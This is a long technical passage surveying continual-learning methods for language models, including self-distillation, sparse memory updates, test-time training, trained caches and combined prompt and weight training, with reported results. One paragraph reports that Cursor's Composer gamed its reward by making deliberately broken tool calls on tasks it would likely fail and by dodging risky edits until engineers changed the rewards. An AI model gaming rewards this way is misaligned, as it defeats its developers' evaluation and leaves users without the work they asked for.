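In the version by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, known as SDFT, the student sees a question x and writes its own answer. The teacher is the same model with an expert's demonstration c added to its context. It goes through the student's answer and, at each token, gives its own probabilities for what should come next. Training then reduces the difference between the two:

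minimise KL( π(· | x, θ) ‖ π(· | x, c) )

π stands for the model's probabilities, and the KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they agree. (In practice the researchers got better results with the two sides swapped, and with a teacher whose weights slowly follow the student's.)

Because the student writes the answers it is trained on, it can learn to recover from its own mistakes, which it can't do in ordinary fine-tuning, where it trains only on the expert's text. The teacher's answers are also closer than the expert's text to what the model would have written anyway, so training needs to change the weights less. After fine-tuning on demonstrations for a tool-use task, the model was almost twice as far from its original behaviour as the teacher was, by the same KL measure.

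Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B learned new facts, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model was trained. The test included both direct questions and indirect ones, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

| How the model got the facts | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
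| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in its context | 91% | 100% |

This is strong evidence that weights can hold new facts in a form the model can use. The method took a lot of preparation, though, since the training questions and answers were about five times as long as the articles. The researchers also taught one model three skills in turn (science questions, tool use and medical reasoning). The model kept the earlier skills as it learned the later ones with SDFT, but lost them with ordinary fine-tuning.

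They also trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical questions whose answers came without any reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning shortened the model's answers and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT preserved most of their length and raised accuracy to 43.7%. A company that fine-tunes a reasoning model on its staff's decisions, without the reasoning behind them, could therefore damage the model's ability to reason.

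SDFT works only if the teacher can interpret the demonstration. A student with 3 billion weights did worse than after ordinary fine-tuning, but one with 7 billion did four percentage points better, and one with 14 billion did seven points better. The student can also copy the teacher's phrasing, such as beginning an answer with "Based on the text..." when it has no text. Shenfeld and colleagues had trouble using SDFT to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model, which is a larger change than adding facts. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT treats the teacher as the complete solution rather than as a hint about which direction to move the student, and that this favours learning over stability.

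A day at work supplies few expert demonstrations, but it does supply error messages and complaints. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use those instead, in a method called SDPO. In their example, a user asks Qwen3-8B for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and then objects, "Don't include n." The teacher sees this feedback f and rereads the student's attempt y token by token. It agrees with most of the code but gives a lower probability to the part that makes the range run up to n. Training minimises

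Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y before t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y before t) )

so most of the change falls on the mistake. Standard reinforcement learning would make all of the attempt's tokens less likely.

On 131 programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while a strong version of the standard method reached 41.2%. The model had practised on the same problems, with half of the tests used to grade it, so these scores measure how well it learned those problems, not how well it would do on new ones. On held-out questions about science and tool use, where the only feedback was a successful attempt, SDPO scored 70.2% and the standard method 66.6%.

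Hübotter and colleagues also trained the model on a single problem while it was trying to solve it. On nine very hard problems, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases. When the model instead kept the feedback in context, it found one in 35.6% of cases, but the context held only 32,000 tokens and began to drop old feedback after roughly a thousand attempts. On most of the hard problems, the teacher could not produce a correct solution at the start, even with feedback from a failed attempt, but its criticism was still good enough to lead the student to one.

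SDPO fails when the feedback is uninformative or the model is too weak to interpret it. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it did worse than standard reinforcement learning. It also becomes unstable if the teacher copies the student's latest weights, because errors in one then carry over to the other.

### Changing only a few weights

A more direct way to limit forgetting is to leave most weights alone. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, built a model with 1.3 billion weights in which one layer is a table of a million memory slots. Each token uses only 32 slots for each of the layer's four heads. When a new fact arrives, the training program scores every slot i:

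score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[ (B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1) ]

c(i) is how often the new text uses the slot, B is a number of batches of ordinary web text (they used 1,000), and bᵢ is how many of those batches use the slot. If all of them do, the logarithm is zero, and the slot stays as it is however often the new text needs it. If none of them does, the logarithm is about 6.9. The program updates the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else. Search engines use the same formula to find the words that distinguish one document from others.

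Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time and in many paraphrases, then tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Scores fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with sparse updates, which taught the new facts at least as well. The model could store a single fact by changing few slots. It needed to change only 25 to learn that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna.

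The experiments cover only facts, which a system could also look up in a document. Lin and colleagues hope the approach will extend to skills such as coding, where it is less clear what a system would look up. That may be difficult because the scoring rule avoids slots that the model uses everywhere, and a skill such as judging the pace of a scene may depend on those slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) scores slots using KL divergence instead, but keeps the assumption that changing commonly used slots does harm.

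### Updates made while reading

The method NVIDIA describes, in which a model goes on training on the text in its context, comes from Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. Their model pays attention only to the last 8,000 tokens. After every thousand tokens it takes a training step:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × average of ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

ℓₜ is the error in predicting token t, and the average runs over the thousand tokens just read. Anything older than the attention window survives only through its effect on W. To protect what the model learned in pre-training, W covers only some of the layers in the last quarter of the network, and each of these has a partner layer that never changes.

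An ordinary model gains little from such steps because its training didn't prepare it for them. Tandon and colleagues therefore include them in training. The model updates itself as it reads a text, and an outer training loop adjusts the starting weights W₀ to reduce the errors the model makes along the way. This is called meta-learning, and it requires taking the gradient of a process that itself contains gradients.

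With 3 billion weights, the model predicted text better on average than one with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and ran 2.7 times faster at that length. But it retrieved a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens of text only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. So it kept what helps with prediction and dropped most of the wording, which is roughly the kind of memory Nesov considers sufficient for a job. The model's lead in prediction also came mostly from early in the text and had nearly disappeared by the end, where long memory should matter most. The learning is temporary too, because the model starts again from W₀ with each new text.

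*In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) avoids the need for a special architecture. Language models already contain blocks that expand each token's representation, transform it, and project it back to its old size. The method freezes the matrices that do the expanding and updates the one that projects back, W, after every 512 to 1,024 tokens. *Select-TTT* (2026) restates the rule, which amounts to

W ← W + η V̂ᵀZ

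Z contains the matrix's inputs for each token in the chunk, and V̂ contains the outputs it should have given, which the method derives from the tokens that followed. Each update therefore links a pattern in the text to what came after it. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) takes its targets from the model's own internal state one position later, instead of learning separate ones. One weakness of the formula is that the update doesn't depend on what W already contains, so if a text repeats itself, nothing in the rule prevents it from storing the same thing again.

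Nested Learning, a more general framework that Google researchers presented in November 2025, treats a model as a set of learning processes inside one another, each updating at its own rate. In an ordinary transformer, the context changes with every token and the weights don't change after release. Hope, Google's prototype, adds memories that update at rates in between, some often and others rarely. Ideally, lasting patterns would pass from the fast memories to the slow ones, much as the hippocampus is thought to transfer memories to the neocortex.

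Tandon and colleagues place Nested Learning among methods that train a small memory M to predict each token's value vector v from its key vector k, the two things a KV cache would store outright:

M ← M − η ∇ ‖M(k) − v‖²

A related method, though not Hope itself, found the passkey in 128,000 tokens only 1% of the time. Memories that update more slowly might help Hope retain more, but any memory of fixed size has to discard some information.

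### Trained caches

The weights can also stay frozen while a developer trains the KV cache. Hazy Research's Cartridges does this for documents. The model first writes conversations about the document, with part of it in context. The developer then trains a small cache Z so that the model answers with Z as it would with the document D:

Z ← Z − η ∇ KL( π(· | D, x) ‖ π(· | Z, x) )

This is also self-distillation, but it stores what the model learns in the cache. The conversations are essential. When Hazy Research trained the cache only to predict the document's text, the model did worse than with the document in context. When the cache was trained on the conversations, the model did equally well with about a thirty-ninth of the memory.

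ReasonCACHE uses the same idea for skills, adjusting the cache to make the right steps in worked solutions more probable.

Because each cache is separate, training a new one can't damage an old one or the model. But the system has to select the right cache to load, much as a harness has to find the right note. Hazy Research found that a model can use several caches together without retraining, but combining the lessons of five hundred working days this way would be harder.

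Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, improve the cache by extra computation, with no training at the time of use. Whenever the model has filled a window of text, it pauses and passes over that window again, in a step they call sleep. Each pass produces new keys and values, and a learned gate α decides how much of the old ones to keep:

K ← (1 − α) × K_new + α × K

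The same rule applies to the values. On unfamiliar code, a model with 1.2 billion weights that made one extra pass needed 2.1 times less context to predict as well as a model that made none. Three extra passes raised this to only 2.4 times. The extra passes resemble reasoning without words, since the model uses more computation on text it has already processed. The model has to be trained to make these passes during pre-training, which multiplies the computation required, and it predicts slightly worse at the start of a text, before it has made any. Whatever the model gains from the passes is still part of the context and disappears when the context does.

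### Twenty facts in a row

Many of these experiments make one large update to a fresh model. An assistant that learned every day would make many small updates, each to weights that earlier ones had already changed. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026) by training twenty invented facts into Qwen3 models, one at a time. One fact was that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some questions asked for the fact itself, and others required reasoning with it, such as whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen (it would melt).

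The researchers repeated each fact in two fixed formats in one condition and used 24 varied examples in another, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences, and contrasts with common knowledge. They graded every answer twice, once strictly, requiring the correct conclusion, and once leniently, accepting any answer that contained the relevant fact. After a single update, the gap between the two grades was 26 to 28 percentage points with repetition and three or four points with varied examples. After repetition, for example, the model could state that zorvathine melts in the cold without concluding that the vessel would melt.

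After all twenty updates, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts when the researchers used repetition, and 46% when they used varied examples. On a second set of facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

O'Neill and colleagues then varied how they taught a single fact separately from how they taught the ten facts that followed. Retention of the first fact depended almost entirely on how they taught the later ones. When they taught the later facts by repetition, the model correctly answered 8% or 9% of questions about the first fact, however they had taught it. When they taught the later facts with varied examples, it correctly answered 44% to 48%. They note that repetition also changed the weights more, which may explain part of the difference.

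The models retained traces of the facts they had forgotten. When a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact, it still typically kept about 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to a plain statement of that fact. About two-thirds of its wrong answers contained something from a fact it had learned later. This suggests that new facts can block access to old ones without erasing them, although nobody showed that the old ones could be recovered. The models ran with thinking mode off, so it is unknown whether a chain of thought could have recovered them.

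Even the better training method, which used varied examples, lowered the model's score on a hundred general questions about mathematics, knowledge and formatting from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty updates. That loss is too large for a commercial model to be worth updating this way for twenty facts.

Self-distillation also did worse here than Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest. Students that learned from their own answers retained 27% or 31%, depending on the direction of the KL divergence, compared with 46% for ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples. Shenfeld and colleagues found self-distillation weak in a model with 3 billion weights, and this one had 4 billion. The teacher was always the latest version of the model, so it also carried the damage from every earlier update. Together, the two studies suggest that self-distillation needs a capable teacher that the updates don't damage.

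Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, address sequences directly, in a method from May 2026 called SCoL. SEAL teaches a model what to train on, while SCoL teaches it where to make the change. The model reads a passage and names up to ten of its 28 layers, and the training program puts adapters on those. During practice, it tries ten such choices for each passage and keeps the one with the highest reward:

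reward = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average accuracy lost on earlier passages

λ sets how heavily forgetting counts. Wang and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-7B a stream of 100 passages. With SEAL's method, it could answer only 1.3% of questions about earlier passages at the end. With SCoL it answered 20.5%, and without the penalty for forgetting 14.6%.

That is a large improvement, but the unmodified model, which had never seen the passages, answered 28.2% correctly. By the end of the stream, the model therefore answered fewer questions correctly than before it started learning. Choosing which layers to update also contributed little to retention, since always updating the last ten retained 20.1%. It did help with learning each new passage. Immediately after the update, the model answered 35.4% correctly, compared with 28.8% when the last ten layers were always updated.

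SCoL looked better on long documents, which the model read in segments before answering a question about them. It scored 42.3% on documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens and 37.0% on longer ones, where fine-tuning on each segment in turn fell to 23.0%. However, these tests used only 40 and 20 documents respectively, and each stream ended after one document.

### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains for long enough can also lose the ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Sutton and his colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell two kinds of picture apart. In one set of runs, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network without hidden layers, even though the tasks had not become harder. Over time, some of the network's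 units stopped responding to anything, others came to duplicate each other, and the weights grew large.

A new network learns well partly because its random starting weights give it many different units to build on. Sutton's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps supplying fresh ones. Alongside normal training, it tracks how useful each unit is:

u ← βu + (1 − β) × |h| × Σ|w|

h is the unit's current output, the w's are the weights on its outgoing connections, and β sets how slowly the estimate changes. A unit scores low if it is usually quiet or if the units it feeds mostly ignore it. At regular intervals, the algorithm replaces a very small share of the lowest-scoring units. Each replacement gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb the network at first, and the algorithm leaves it alone for a while so that it can become useful. Networks trained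 this way went on learning over thousands of tasks.

The algorithm does not prevent forgetting, and might even add to it, because a unit that matters only for an old task looks useless during the current one. It is also unclear how soon a large language model would need the algorithm. Sequences of twenty facts or a hundred passages are too short to show this, but an assistant that updated its weights after every task would make more than two thousand updates within months.

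### What reasoning contributes

SEAL's implications and the 24 varied examples come from reasoning, as do the inferences that Lampinen and colleagues added to their training data. The model does this reasoning once, while the new information is in its context, and can later recall the result without repeating the steps.

The training data doesn't need to include every conclusion. In one control, O'Neill and colleagues used only rewordings and simple recall questions, with no worked applications, and the gap between lenient and strict grades still shrank from 27.4 to 5.4 percentage points. Much of the benefit seems to come from training on the fact in many forms. This makes it easier for a model to write the training data, since rewording a rule is less risky than predicting how people will apply it.

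Reasoning can also supply tests. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own test questions while it still has the passage in context, so SEAL would no longer depend on ready-made ones. For long documents, Wang and colleagues use no questions and instead reward updates that make the text more probable. This is a poor test of understanding, because repeating a sentence also makes it more probable but may leave the model unable to use it. A question such as "May one manager release €12,400?" is a much better test of whether the model understands the signature rule.

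But a model that misreads the rule will probably repeat the mistake in both the lesson and the exam it writes, and so pass the exam. SDPO is safer in this respect because its feedback comes from outside the model, such as from a program crash or a person's objection. For an assistant, the controller's reversals would provide this outside feedback.

### From small models to large ones

Frontier developers routinely fine-tune their models and train them with reinforcement learning, in large planned runs. Cursor's Tab shows that frequently updating a model based on its use can also work commercially, for one narrow skill. A simple kind of updating, done as the model reads, is more widespread. Tandon and colleagues explain that layers such as Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen 3.6 27B uses, are in effect a small linear memory that trains on each token as it arrives. Like their own method, these layers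 reset with each new context.

The published evidence for the newer methods comes from much smaller models.

| Method | Largest model tested, in weights | Effect of model size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SDFT | 14 billion | Lead over fine-tuning grows |
| SDPO | 8 billion | Lead over standard reinforcement learning grows |
| SEAL | 7 billion | Little evidence |
| SCoL | 7 billion | Little evidence |
| End-to-end test-time training | 3 billion | Lead over full attention shrinks at first, then roughly levels off |
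| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | Little evidence |

Self-distillation has the best prospects at frontier scale, because it depends on the teacher's ability to learn from its context, and the strongest models of 2026 are far better at that than Qwen2.5-7B. Forgetting is harder to predict, because a larger model has more room to keep facts apart but also many more abilities that an update could damage. O'Neill and colleagues found the same gap between reciting and using a fact in models with 4 and 8 billion weights, but they ran their full sequence of twenty facts mainly on the smaller model.

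## The case for dividing new information between notes and weights

An assistant could divide what it learns between notes and weights. On this view, notes suit facts that belong to one workplace or may soon change, and weights suit skills and patterns that stay the same for years. For example, the €10,000 signature limit could stay in a file, where the finance manager can change it in seconds, while training teaches the model to look for such limits before paying anything. Most people who hold this view expect notes, context windows and training methods to keep improving until the remaining gap stops mattering much, rather than a single breakthrough to close it.

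*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the goal as an algorithm that learns from a few examples, as models do in context, while experience gradually restructures the system. Dividing new information between notes and weights is a way to manage without such an algorithm.

### Notes now, a better model later

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post from early 2026, gives a simple version of the argument. When a model finishes a task, it writes a few short memories and detailed documentation. The harness loads the memories in every later session, while the documentation stays on disk until the model needs it. The weights stay fixed until the developer releases a new model, which inherits the notes, then corrects and shortens them.

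The author gives the example of a context window of a million tokens, half of which a task uses. If the model does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of new memories, the other half lasts 50 days, by which time a new model may be out. The author considers 1,000 tokens per task a lot, since most memories only need to point to a document. If the model added only 1,000 tokens a day, that half would last 500 days.

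According to the post, notes worked badly at first because they are hard to write. A model has to judge what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and predict how the copy will react to the notes. The post suggests training this skill directly. One copy would do a task and write notes, and another would do a second task with those notes. The reward would depend on both results, minus a penalty for length. About nine in ten of the second tasks would come from the same line of work and most of the rest from unrelated ones, so the model also learns when to ignore its notes. The idea was untested when the post was written, but Engram's gains from training a model to use notes suggest something like it could work.

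Other work supports keeping some new information in notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave an agent with frozen weights an external memory that let it build on verdicts about its work and later corrections. Using the model Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often with this memory as with a fixed collection of documents to search. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a general design in which an inner loop updates the stored knowledge after each experience and an outer loop adjusts the rules for managing that knowledge based on the agent's performance.

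In the comments on *Prosaic Continual Learning*, one reader objects that a model can learn the rules of chess in context but can't learn to play like the best humans from a similar number of games. The author answers that a model could write down its mistakes and the reasons for them, and a fresh copy would then play better. It probably would, but the reader's point is that notes on some skills are useless until the model has practised those skills. Another reader suggests fine-tuning in layers. A company could train a model for legal work, then for one country's law, then for one firm and one department, and leave only the rest to documents and long contexts. This goes further than the post's own division between notes and weights, because the weights would also hold some firm-specific information.

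### Retraining on what users do

A developer can also train the next release of a model on experience from use. Most companies release a new model every few months, but Cursor does so far more often. It now applies this method to Composer, a model that writes and edits code, as well as to its Tab feature. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the updated model for new weaknesses, and releases it. In a comparative test with real users, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

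These improvements are small, though they come from real work. Composer also learned some bad habits. Cursor at first threw out examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it started asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards. A company that let its own assistant learn this way would need someone to watch for similar problems.

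*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a short essay, argues that frequent retraining is "only a bandaid". It distinguishes a model's general understanding of the world from its record of the current situation. Retraining on successful coding sessions improves the general understanding, but the record of the current situation exists only in the KV cache. A model could therefore get better at programming every month and still be unable to take over a programmer's job.

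The invoice assistant shows why this is a fair objection to retraining alone. A five-hour cycle is quick enough to get Monday's rule into the weights by Friday, but if the finance manager's message is 100 tokens in a batch of a billion, it makes up only a ten-millionth of the training data. The rule shouldn't have much influence on the weights anyway, because it would be wrong for every other company. Notes handle this case easily, so the objection is weaker against a system that uses both notes and retraining.

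Patel's video editor is a harder case for the combined system, because his taste may be too personal for shared weights and too subtle for notes. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but they also say training needs large batches to make progress, and one podcast won't produce enough data for those.

### Learning that builds on earlier learning

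In his May 2026 essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that researchers have spent too long on forgetting, partly because they studied small networks. In wider networks, updates for different tasks overlap less, so they interfere less with each other. Even when a network's performance on an old task collapses, its inner layers often still contain what it learned, and researchers can recover the skill fairly easily by retraining the output layers.

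He thinks current models are weakest at cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and may come to understand the earlier ones better. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, yet they learn a new field less efficiently or reliably than one would expect. They can learn a great deal within a context, but there is no general method for carrying what they learned into the next one.

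Lampinen sees two ways forward. One is to combine existing methods, so that a system writes notes and inferences, retrieves them when they are relevant, and eventually trains on them. He says this is often too costly or technically difficult, especially if each user needs separate updates, but he expects it to get easier as smaller models become more capable. Even so, the combination may not be enough, because a context can't hold unlimited notes and developers can't train on every conversation. The other is to remove the boundary between context and weights. Connections in the brain change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime, and Lampinen suggests that AI systems may likewise need several kinds of learning that work together at every timescale.

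Under the first option, the same lesson can start as a note and later move into the weights, unlike in a fixed division between facts and skills. A developer would still have to decide which lessons to move. A habit that has worked for a year is a good candidate, but the signature limit isn't, even if the note is old, because the company could change it at any time. Lampinen adds that a model may not need continual learning to reach a given goal. For example, it can learn a new area of mathematics less efficiently than a mathematician and still find something new there.

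### GEPA and GRPO

Two studies from 2026 compare or combine learning through text with learning through weights. Both use GEPA, which improves a model's instructions, and forms of GRPO, which improves its weights. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, describe GEPA as a loop:

1. Choose a prompt from the current collection.
2. Let the model attempt a few problems with it, and record the reasoning, tool calls and errors.
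3. Have a second model read the record, work out what went wrong, and edit the prompt.
4. Score the new prompt on a fixed set of problems, and drop any prompt that another one beats overall without doing worse on any problem.

The last step keeps prompts that are mediocre on average but the best on a few problems, so their advice stays available. *GEPA* (2025) found that the method learned much faster than GRPO and scored higher in the end, even though GRPO had 24,000 attempts to learn from.

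GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is a common version of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), comparing attempts within the group removes the need for a second network, typically as large as the model itself, to estimate how good each attempt is.

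How much a model learns this way depends on how much the rewards differ, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. GEPA can still learn from failed attempts because its second model reads them and may identify where they went wrong.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, is the broadest comparison of the two approaches. It covers two methods that rewrite text (GEPA and ACE), four that retrain the weights (ordinary fine-tuning, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO), and two that compress context (Cartridges and in-place test-time training). The researchers applied each method to the same model, Qwen3-8B, over a series of stages. After each stage, they also tested the model on the earlier and later stages.

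| What changes | Test | Did well | Did badly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The domain | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT, SDPO | GEPA, ACE |
| Some facts | Wikipedia, November 2025 to February 2026 | GRPO, and GEPA on the changed facts | SDFT |
| A noisy trend | Share prices after annual reports, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT, Cartridges | GRPO, GEPA, ACE |
| The situation, through the agent's own actions | Linked steps in web apps such as Gmail | ACE and fine-tuning, the only two tested | |

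In the test of new domains, SDFT was the only method whose three scores all ended at or above where they started. Answers in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the forgetting in other methods may have been the model answering in the last task's format. The two compression methods were steadier than the prompts but didn't accumulate much.

Each stage of the revised-facts test used 500 facts that had changed on Wikipedia and a separate set that had not. On a scale from 0 to 1, GEPA scored 0.18 on the first batch of changed facts and 0.24 on the third, the highest of any method. Over the same stages, its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA selected prompts only by their scores on changed facts, so nothing discouraged edits that made other answers worse. This loss should be easy to undo by removing the prompt, because the weights are unchanged. SDFT changed the weights, and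 its score on stable facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did better than the other weight methods, averaging 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts without a matching loss on stable ones.

These figures call for some caution because the test had only 50 stable facts, so GEPA's loss amounts to about three of them, and many of the "changes" were just reformatting or reordered lists. When the researchers removed such cases and gave partial credit, the trade-off between changed and stable facts largely disappeared. Ordinary fine-tuning and SDFT then learned almost nothing but also did almost no damage, while GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on the last batch, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

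SDFT did poorly on new facts in the July study but well in the work of Shenfeld and colleagues, probably because the July researchers altered the method. They used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which pulls the student back towards its earlier behaviour. Their version of SDPO also differs from the original, since it trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of keeping a model close to its earlier version than about either published method.

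In the test of noisy drift, methods had to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. Each report contains very little information about this, so a method has to gather weak evidence over years. SDFT's accuracy stayed near 50% on past years and rose to about 62% on future ones. GRPO got worse, probably because it kept reinforcing answers that had been right by luck. GEPA added general advice about reading financial reports, but this didn't help with later years. However, there were only 50 test reports for each year, and few future years remained by the end of the series. If the 62% comes from a single year, random guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time.

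In the last test, each step depended on the one before. An agent might create a label in Gmail, rename it, and then apply it to an email. ACE's playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. However, the researchers held back no chains for testing, so the playbook may contain advice about the chains it was tested on. Qwen3-8B failed every chain of three or more steps. After the researchers fine-tuned it on a stronger model's successful attempts, it completed 40.0% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step ones. The playbook and the fine-tuning were tested on models of different sizes, so the results can't show which works better.

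The researchers attribute models' low success on long chains partly to their poor use of long histories. Much of it may simply be because every step in a chain has to succeed. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 70% of single Gmail steps without any learning. If each step in a chain independently had that same chance of success, the model would complete 34% of three-step chains and 3% of ten-step chains. It actually completed 30% of the three-step chains and none of the ten-step ones.

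The study concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings, but none of its eight methods looks up facts in a searchable store, so the result doesn't rule out dividing new information between notes and weights. GEPA had to fit both changing facts and general instructions into one prompt, which is a poor way to keep notes. More importantly for the question of reasoning, Qwen3-8B ran with its reasoning mode off in the first three tests, so it couldn't first work out whether an instruction written for finance applies to a biology question. That check might prevent some of GEPA's losses, and the researchers say that larger models or reasoning modes could change the ranking.

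### Training prompts and weights together

Tiwari and colleagues did use reasoning mode in most of their experiments, which date from May 2026. They treat prompts as "fast weights", which are easy to change, and the model's own weights as slow ones. Before every six updates to the weights, GEPA revises a set of four or eight prompts, with GPT-5.2 as the editor. The model's eight attempts at each problem are then split among those prompts, and a variant of GRPO compares all eight attempts. Training therefore rewards the better answers whether they came from a better prompt or a lucky attempt.

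The main experiments used models with 8 billion weights on three tasks: predicting the output of a program, solving maths problems, and finding the Wikipedia pages needed to check a claim. On all three, the combination took fewer steps to match the best score of reinforcement learning alone. It also levelled off at a higher score, according to curves fitted to the results.

| Task | Steps needed by reinforcement learning alone, relative to both together | Final level, reinforcement learning alone | Final level, both together |
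| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program output | 3.0 times as many | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 1.4 times as many | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Fact checking | 3.0 times as many | 17.3% | 25.0% |

GEPA makes extra attempts to test prompts. Even counting those, the combination needed about half as many attempts on the first and last tasks and 16% fewer in mathematics. Each step on the program task took twice as long, so the combination saved only about a third of the time.

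Some of this advantage may come from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than the one in training. As a control, the researchers had GEPA improve the prompt once, then used that prompt throughout reinforcement learning. On program output, this scored 41.5%, compared with 41.4% for reinforcement learning alone and 43.7% for the full method. Improving the prompt once wasn't enough to match the full method, but the full method also gave GPT-5.2 many more chances to help.

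The clearest evidence for text came from a puzzle in which the model had to find a path through a network and almost always failed. Reinforcement learning alone made no progress for about 250 steps, because when every attempt in a group fails, there is no better one to reinforce. The combined method, which also used GEPA to analyze the failures, began to succeed after about 50 steps.

The combination's effect on forgetting is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. At the same accuracy, it changed the model's original behaviour up to 70% less, which usually goes with less forgetting. But when the researchers trained a model on fact checking, program output and physics in turn, every method kept about the same fact-checking score, 44% to 46%. The combination was better at learning the next task, reaching 39.8% during the program stage, while reinforcement learning alone rose from 18.5%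 to a peak of 21.1%. Mixing in old examples didn't help, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the original model. With the tasks in another order, the combination was still ahead on average but finished behind on the last task.

The difference was even larger after training on mathematics. A model that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning alone then failed to learn fact checking, and its accuracy dropped to about zero within 40 steps. A model given the combined training learned fact checking almost as well as a fresh model. The first model's failure looks like the loss of plasticity that Sutton and his colleagues found in smaller networks, and here a single earlier task was enough to cause it.

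### Where the gains ended up

Tiwari and colleagues tested the new prompts and the trained weights separately to see what each contributed. On fact checking, the trained weights scored 11.6% with the original prompt, the new prompt scored 10.6% with the original weights, and the two together scored 21.2%. In mathematics, nearly all the gain came from the weights, which raised the score from 20.0% to 47.2%.

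The researchers attribute the mathematics result to the model they started from, though the division of labour also predicts it, since solving problems is a skill. Qwen3-8B was already too good at mathematics to improve much, so they used a model of their own that was worse at following instructions. A model that ignores much of its prompt can't gain much from a better prompt, whatever the subject.

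The prompts don't fit a split between facts and skills either. GEPA filled them with warnings about the model's habits, such as not making up numbers when a calculation gets long, and checking whether a count is off by one. A person would learn these things through practice. They ended up in text because the editor could describe them after reading a few failures, long before there were enough updates to train them into the weights. Whether a lesson belongs in notes or weights may depend more on how easily somebody can put it into words than on whether it is a fact or a skill.

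Text and weights trained together also come to depend on each other. On program output, the jointly trained weights scored 43.1% with their prompt but only 25.1% without it, well below the 38.1% that reinforcement learning reached with no special prompt. On fact checking, a prompt GEPA had written for the untrained model gave 17.9% instead of 21.2%. This weakens one of Mowshowitz's arguments for notes, that a new model can read its predecessor's files. A note giving the signature limit should work with any model, but advice about one model's mistakes may not suit the next.

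The researchers also tried moving the lessons in the text into the weights, the step that Lampinen's first option depends on. They used self-distillation, with the prompted model as the teacher. The student did better than the untrained model with the prompt, but stayed well below the full method. So some of a lesson can move from text to weights, though in this case direct practice against a reward still worked better.

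Each 200-step stage of this training used more than 50,000 attempts, and a program graded nearly all of them. On open-ended medical questions, which another model graded, the combination still led, but by less. A developer can arrange that much practice before release. An assistant that handles a few invoices a day can't pay the same invoice eight times to see which attempt was best, so it would have to learn from far less.

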